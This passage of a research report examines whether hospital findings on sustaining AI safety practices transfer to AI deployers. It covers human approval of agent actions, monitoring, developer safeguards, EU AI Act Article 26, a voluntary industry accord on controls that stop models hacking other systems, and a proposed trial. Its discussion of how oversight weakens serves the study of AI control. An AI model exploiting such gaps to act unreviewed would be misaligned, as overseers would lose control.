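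Use has since grown. The federal office for health information technology reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, and about four in five of those hospitals said they evaluated or monitored it after introducing it. The questions in the two surveys were not identical, so the results do not show how much monitoring increased. The answers were also self-reported, and a hospital that checked one model once could truthfully say that it evaluates its AI, as could one that reviews every model monthly.

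Hospitals' unequal resources make it harder to spread AI tools safely. Small independent hospitals are the least likely to have data scientists, and their patients may differ most from the patients whose data the developer used to train the model. If a tool fails there, it may take longer for anyone to notice.

Penda's silent mode is one practical way to test a tool locally. A hospital can run the tool in the background, compare its alerts with what happens to patients, and show staff the alerts only if the alerts prove useful. This tests the model but doesn't test how staff will respond to its alerts.

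### Clinicians' comments on AI-written notes

Many US doctors now use an AI scribe, which listens to the conversation with a patient and drafts the notes, mainly to save time. One inexpensive way for hospitals to detect its mistakes is to let doctors comment on each note as they use it.

In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined physicians' comments about an AI scribe in a large US hospital system. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 physicians used one company's scribe in 50,123 patient visits and left 467 written comments. The researchers removed 77 that did not concern safety and grouped the rest by topic. The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned medication, including wrong doses and misspelled drug names. Others described invented diagnoses, missing discussions of surgery, or statements credited to the wrong person.

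Of the 470 physicians, 415 left no comments and one left 151. A group of 67 comments about sleep medicine seems to come from a single specialist, so it does not show that the scribe is unusually bad at sleep medicine.

These comments show that certain errors happen, but not how often, because physicians may correct an error without reporting it, as Dai and colleagues point out. If physicians reported one faulty note in ten, the 390 remaining comments would represent about 3,900 faulty notes, and if they reported one in a hundred, about 39,000. A fall in comments over time would be just as hard to interpret, because the scribe might have improved or physicians might have stopped reporting errors.

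A hospital could estimate the error rate by having someone compare a random sample of notes with recordings of the visits. This costs more than waiting for comments, but it would also catch errors that the physician missed, which are the most dangerous because nobody has corrected them.

### The Joint Commission's guidance and certification

The Joint Commission, which sets standards for US healthcare organisations, has begun to promote safety practices for AI. In June 2025 it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians (Joint Commission, 2025), and the two released their first guidance on 17 September. The guidance recommends that organisations have policies for AI, test tools locally and monitor them (ASHE, *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*). It also covers privacy, data security, bias and the reporting of safety events,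 and it is not binding (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*).

In June 2026, the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification based on this guidance, as DHInsights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) reports. A week earlier, CHAI had released detailed playbooks to help organisations prepare. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists the certification's five areas: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring, and training and transparency.

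The certification assesses whether the organisation has sound governance and practices. It does not assess individual AI products or particular uses of them, as the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) explains. A certified hospital could therefore still use a sepsis model that works badly on its patients, although it should be more likely to discover the problem.

The certification was less than four months old in early October 2026, and there seem to be no published figures yet on how many organisations have it or whether it has made their use of AI safer. High uptake alone would not show that it had, because a hospital can have a monitoring policy that nobody follows. Ontario's hospitals reported near-universal use of the surgical checklist with no clear fall in deaths. Because the scheme is voluntary, the first hospitals to be certified will probably be those that already had the staff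 and money to test their AI tools, so good results there may not be due to certification.

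## Whether the findings carry over to other AI deployers

Like Penda's clinics, many banks, employers, software firms and public bodies that use AI systems rely on a person to check the output. This check matters most for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and can act on other software, for example by deleting files or sending payments. Research on how these organisations sustain such checks consists mostly of surveys and interviews, so the hospital evidence is useful only if the same mechanisms operate in both settings.

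### What deployers report and what researchers have observed

Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in deployment, and interviewed 20 deployment teams for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). According to a summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. Teams deliberately limited their agents' freedom to keep the systems stable.

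Human checking therefore seems common. But these figures describe how teams say they built their agents, and don't show whether the person who steps in after ten steps reads what the agent has done. They also date from 2025, and teams may since have let agents work longer on their own.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports on interviews with 17 software developers who use agents, 12 of whom worked at the same company. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so they could review the results afterwards instead of watching in real time. That is reasonable for code, which a developer can discard, but it would not work for a payment.

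Evidence on monitoring is also indirect. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, who wanted better tools for tracking performance and fairness and more help with fixing problems in live systems. This suggests that monitoring is difficult, but it doesn't show how many organisations do it well.

Incident records are better evidence of what happens in practice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Automated monitors probably miss a larger share than this, because the analysis could include only detected incidents. The companies that run these services also probably have better monitoring than most of their customers.

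The evidence on who takes responsibility is even weaker. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, claims that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends naming a reviewer and recording what would make that person intervene, whom they would alert and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The claim about organisational charts matches the paper compliance seen in hospitals, but it is one practitioner's impression.

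*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports a similar gap between recommendations and practice: most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, even though risk managers need to look beyond intended uses. The review concentrates on the most capable general-purpose systems, so its findings may apply more to developers than to an insurer that buys a chatbot. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) adds that researchers have rarely checked whether legal duties take effect when a deployed system causes harm.

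None of these surveys and reviews compares deployers that had help with a safety practice to similar deployers that had no help. A controlled study of that kind may exist, but this work cannot substitute for one.

### Mechanisms that should carry over

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI is not so new that safety has to start from scratch. They trace disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to organisational causes, including constant rush, poor communication about known risks, and risk management that staff perform as a ritual. They see the same conditions in technology companies. Their evidence can't show how much each fault raises the risk, because it comes from organisations that had disasters, and others may have had the same faults without one.

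The case that the findings carry over is strongest for one mechanism, the selection of early successes and willing adopters, because part of that problem is arithmetic and applies to a call centre as much as to an ICU.

Willing adopters may also have more money. Most of the developers interviewed about overseeing agents worked for well-resourced technology firms, where cost had little influence on their oversight methods. A safeguard that needs an expensive second model to check every action might work well there but be unaffordable for a small accounting firm. Data that companies share voluntarily have a similar bias. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, warn that companies on good terms with a government may be the ones that share information with it.

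Paper compliance should carry over too, since pressing an "approve" button takes no more thought than ticking a box. The health workers in Nigeria who reviewed a model's advice were only slightly better than chance at picking the useful parts, even with a patient in front of them. Deployers have an advantage over hospitals because software can record how long each request was open. If a reviewer approves 300 requests in two seconds each, a manager can find out without sending an observer. A longer time is weaker evidence of careful review, because the reviewer may have been doing something else.

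Support for a safeguard may weaken even within a single site, because a company can double its use of an agent in a week, whereas a hospital inserts only as many central lines as its patients need. Suppose a reviewer has 400 minutes a day and the agent sends 200 requests, so each gets two minutes. If the number rises to 1,000, each gets 24 seconds. The safeguard is still in place, and the approval rate may still be 100%, but the review is much weaker. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar problem with automated monitoring, where people struggle to keep up with the volume of alerts.

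Staff turnover will also reduce the share of trained reviewers if nobody trains their replacements. Turnover may matter as much for AI deployers as it does for hospitals, but this is only a guess, because how fast reviewers leave and whether deployers train new ones are open questions.

### Differences that could limit the comparison

Hospitals can compare infections per 1,000 line days, but AI deployers have no agreed measure of harm per use. They don't even agree on what to count. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's records and a technician restores them an hour later. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes near harms, so it could accept this case. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" generally requires harm that has already happened, such as a death or serious damage to property. Sidhu and colleagues also note that nobody has settled whether one model's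 failure at many sites is one incident or many.

The number of uses is just as hard to obtain. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask companies for total use, use by industry and the purpose of requests, any of which could serve as the denominator.

This objection applies mainly to comparisons of overall harm. A programme that spreads one practice can define its own rate, such as the share of irreversible actions that a person reviewed beforehand. Researchers learned from hospital figures even though, as the English ICUs showed, those were never perfectly comparable either.

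Deployers may also refuse to share data with competitors, because rivals could use detailed figures on AI use to find gaps in the market. Banks are therefore unlikely to compare results as openly as some of Keystone's teams did. They might still send figures to a neutral body that publishes only totals. Stein and colleagues give the example of Britain's statistics office, which receives aggregated data from payment companies. Anonymous comparison therefore seems possible, but the sense of community in Michigan would be harder to reproduce.

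A more serious difference is that a catheter stays much the same from year to year, but a developer may change an AI system soon after the deployer has checked it. If the developer updates the system every three months and the deployer tests it once a year, just after an update, the deployer uses the version it tested for only a quarter of the year.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on evidence from an earlier use of a system. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was enough evidence for using it in the new airliner. According to Kroll and colleagues, the airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody had explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal crashes followed.

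The hospital findings remain relevant when AI systems change often, but they are incomplete. Chambers and colleagues argued that a fixed programme fits less well as its surroundings change. At an AI deployer, the system that staff supervise changes too, so the deployer also has to repeat its tests after each major update or arrange to keep an older version until it has tested the new one.

Finally, one faulty model can fail at many sites at once. Infections in different ICUs are mostly separate events, which is why pooling units makes the figures more reliable. Failures of a shared model are correlated, and pooling then helps much less. If n sites have results with an average correlation of r, they provide about as much information about the average as this number of independent sites:

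n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If outcomes at 40 sites have a pairwise correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure), they provide as much evidence as 40 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.2), or about 4.5, independent sites. A year without a serious failure at 40 companies that use the same model is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing sites that use the same model. If a bad update affects sites with and without a safety programme equally, the difference between the two groups should stay about the same. This comparison is less helpful for estimating the risk of a failure across all sites, and hospital studies offer little guidance on that risk.

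### Safeguards that the developer builds in

If the developer of a shared system makes the agent wait for approval before deleting anything, every deployer gets that safeguard without training its staff. Hospitals rarely have this advantage, though standard drug orders may have given similar help to the VA surgeons who continued to stop antibiotics on time.

Some built-in safeguards don't need the deployer's attention. Sidhu and colleagues describe how providers screen their systems' inputs and outputs with automated filters, then run slower checks on suspicious exchanges. Kroll and colleagues think it is even better to design a system so that the hazard doesn't exist. For example, an agent could be allowed to move files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, but not to delete them permanently.

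Deployers may be able to switch a safeguard off, though, and they will sometimes have good reasons. A company that uses an agent to clean up test data does not want to approve 10,000 deletions. Developers also have little control over openly released models, which a deployer can run on its own computers.

A safeguard may be ineffective even if it stays on. Suppose 80% of deployers leave approval switched on and their reviewers properly read 60% of the requests. If all deployers have similar numbers of actions, only 48% of actions are properly checked (0.8 × 0.6). Reviewers may also read less carefully over the years, even if the setting never changes. A developer also can't know which actions are irreversible in every business. It can recognise a command to delete a file, but it may not recognise that an ordinary email commits a company to a contract.

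A sensible arrangement would be to switch approval on by default and require a named manager to give a reason before turning it off. The developer could then report what share of its customers have turned it off. This process measure would take little effort to collect across thousands of sites, although it would show only the 80%, not the 60%. Kroll and colleagues would probably still object to relying on it, because they argue that safe components do not add up to a safe system.

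### Sponsors, feedback and champions at a deployer

The three conditions that hospital staff credit with sustainment all have plausible equivalents:

| Condition | What it could look like | What supports it | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive sponsor | A senior manager who can shut the agent down, pays for reviewers' time and sees every incident report | Hospital executives removed practical obstacles, such as missing supplies | That having a sponsor keeps reviewers careful |
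| Measured feedback | Reviewers learn how many faulty requests they caught, and how colleagues did | Many trials among clinicians, with small average gains | That the gains are similar for AI reviewers and last |
| Local champion | A respected colleague who does the same job and shows others when to refuse a request | Indirect evidence from hospitals, and Penda's package of support | That the champion adds anything to the rest of the package |

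The interview questions for leaders in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offer a practical way to check whether an organisation has a sponsor. They cover who monitors the system, what would make the leaders shut it down and how they track incidents. A manager who can't say what would make them shut the system down is probably a sponsor in name only. Asking these questions does not show whether good answers prevent harm.

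If an agent seldom makes a serious mistake, a reviewer who approves everything will nearly always be right and will learn nothing from a monthly report of zero incidents. To make feedback more useful, the deployer could occasionally insert a faulty request that the software will block even if the reviewer approves it. Staff would need to know that this happens, though not when.

The deployer should probably choose a champion who uses the agent every day rather than one from the compliance department. This follows from the hospital finding that trust matters, but nobody seems to have tested it.

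### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require some deployers to have parts of this arrangement. Article 26 applies to "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives software that sorts job applications or scores people's credit as examples. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers of these systems to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
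- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk;
- tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents immediately;
- keep the system's logs, where they control them, for at least six months;
- inform workers before using such a system in the workplace.

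Giving overseers authority and support is close to what a good executive sponsor does. It also addresses a weakness of the surgical and line-insertion checklists, which did little where a nurse could not stop a doctor. But Article 26 does not require deployers to measure how many errors overseers catch or to give overseers feedback. A company could therefore give a trained, competent reviewer the authority to intervene and never find out that the reviewer had stopped reading the requests. Logs kept only for the six-month minimum would also be too short to show whether a practice lasted a year.

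Deployers do not have to comply yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force a few days earlier and postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the delay covers deployers as well as providers. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national oversight among the reasons.

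Those dates still stood in late November 2026, when Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advised companies not to expect another extension, because the law's fixed dates do not depend on the standards being ready. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists a separate rule requiring providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities to comply as well.

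Nearly all deployers already have a related duty concerning what their staff know about AI, but the Omnibus weakened it. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that organisations previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to support their learning. A deployer could meet the new wording by offering a course, which is easier to document than what staff know.

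The delay lets researchers measure what deployers do before Article 26 applies. Without that baseline, they will have the same problem as those who studied the national roll-outs in hospitals. Even with a baseline, any improvement could be due to better software or a general trend rather than Article 26, because the article will apply to every deployer of stand-alone systems from the same date.

### The White House accord

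The American equivalent is voluntary and concerns a different group of companies. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists its four layers:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and prevent them from hacking other systems;
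2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives the reviewers' reports.

On paper, this includes a sponsor (the board committee) and feedback (the two sets of reviews). But the signatories are mainly developers, and they agreed to control their own models, not to help a bank or a city council supervise an agent. Microsoft's chief executive attended the event but did not sign. The accord could still help other deployers if it leads developers to build better safeguards into their products.

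The companies had few results to show by early December. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the same deadlines.

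Comparing the companies later will be difficult because the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Each company could choose an evaluator and a test that suit it. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reports in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* that the president called the arrangement "self-policing". If the six companies do well, their results will still be a poor guide to companies that did not sign, because the six were willing to adopt the accord first.

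### A trial with 40 deployers

A trial could test whether the hospital pattern holds for AI deployers. Suppose researchers recruit 40 organisations whose AI agents can take irreversible actions, such as deleting records, paying money or sending messages to customers. Under the practice being spread, a person must review and approve each of these actions before the agent carries it out. Twenty organisations volunteer, and 20 join because a parent company or an important customer requires it.

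The researchers put the organisations into four groups of ten, with five of each kind in every group, and choose the starting order at random. Each group gets six months of help, consisting of training, a coach, a paid champion and monthly feedback:

| Group | Waiting | Help | Year after help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quarter 1 | Quarters 2–3 | Quarters 4–7 |
| 2 | Quarters 1–2 | Quarters 3–4 | Quarters 5–8 |
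| 3 | Quarters 1–3 | Quarters 4–5 | Quarters 6–9 |
| 4 | Quarters 1–4 | Quarters 5–6 | Quarters 7–10 |

In this stepped-wedge design, nobody is still waiting for help by quarter 5, so there is no comparison group for the year after help ends. The researchers therefore also choose half of each group at random to keep the help for that extra year, while the other half lose it on schedule.

The main measure is observed use of the approval step. Every quarter, the researchers draw 50 irreversible actions at random from each agent's activity logs and use screen recordings to check whether someone opened the details and approved each action before the agent took it. They sample from the activity logs because the approval records would leave out any action that bypassed approval. They also insert ten faulty requests that a careful reviewer should refuse, and they block these requests from taking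 effect even if someone approves them.

Counting actual harm would not work because serious errors would be too rare. If one irreversible action in 2,000 is seriously wrong and each organisation's agent takes 1,000 such actions a year, the 40 organisations together would expect about 20 serious errors a year without the safeguard. That is too few to show reliably that the safeguard had halved the number. A single organisation that saw no errors in a year could still, by the 3/n rule, have an error rate as high as 3 per 1,000, which is six times the assumed rate.

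The trial is large enough to show whether the help works at first. Suppose observed use varies between organisations with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. In quarter 2, comparing the ten that have started with the 30 still waiting gives a standard error of:

20 × √(1/10 + 1/30) = 7.3 points

BetterBirth's coaches achieved a gain of 31 points, which would be more than four times that.

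Fading is harder to detect. A simple comparison of the 20 organisations that lost help with the 20 that kept it has a standard error of 6.3 points. The researchers can reduce this by adjusting for each organisation's observed use at the end of the first six months. If use at that point has a correlation of 0.7 with use a year later, the standard error falls to 6.3 × √(1 − 0.7²), or 4.5 points. The trial would then have about an 80% chance of detecting an extra loss of 13 points, which is what BetterBirth lost after its coaches left.

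The researchers should decide in advance what each result would mean:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Use rises with help, then falls by at least 9 points more where help ended | For transfer, because the practice depends on support as it often did in hospitals |
| Use rises with help, and the extra loss where help ended is 1 point or less | Against transfer of fading, because the 95% interval excludes a loss of 10 points |
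| Use rises with help, and the extra loss is between 1 and 9 points | Inconclusive |
| Waiting organisations improve just as fast | The help adds little, so the trial can't show whether its effect fades |
| Approval records show nearly 100%, but observed use is much lower | For transfer of paper compliance |

The inserted faulty requests provide a check on the second result. If reviewers still open every request a year later but refuse far fewer of the faulty ones, the practice has lasted without its protective effect. The faulty requests may also keep reviewers in both halves of the trial more alert than they would otherwise be, which would make it harder to see that effect fade.

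Comparing the volunteers with the organisations that had to join would show whether willing adopters do better. This evidence would be weaker than the rest because the researchers can't assign willingness at random. They should also spread each developer's customers evenly across the groups, so that the effect of a product update isn't mistaken for an effect of the programme.

The greatest threat to the result is that organisations may stop sharing data once they stop getting help. As in the hospital follow-ups, those that have dropped the practice are the most likely to do so. If four of the 20 withdrew after their observed use had fallen 50 points below the others', the reported average would be 10 points too high, an error as large as the loss the trial is supposed to rule out. Before the trial starts, the researchers should get every organisation to agree to send them its logs and recordings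 automatically until the end of the follow-up year, even if it stops using the practice.
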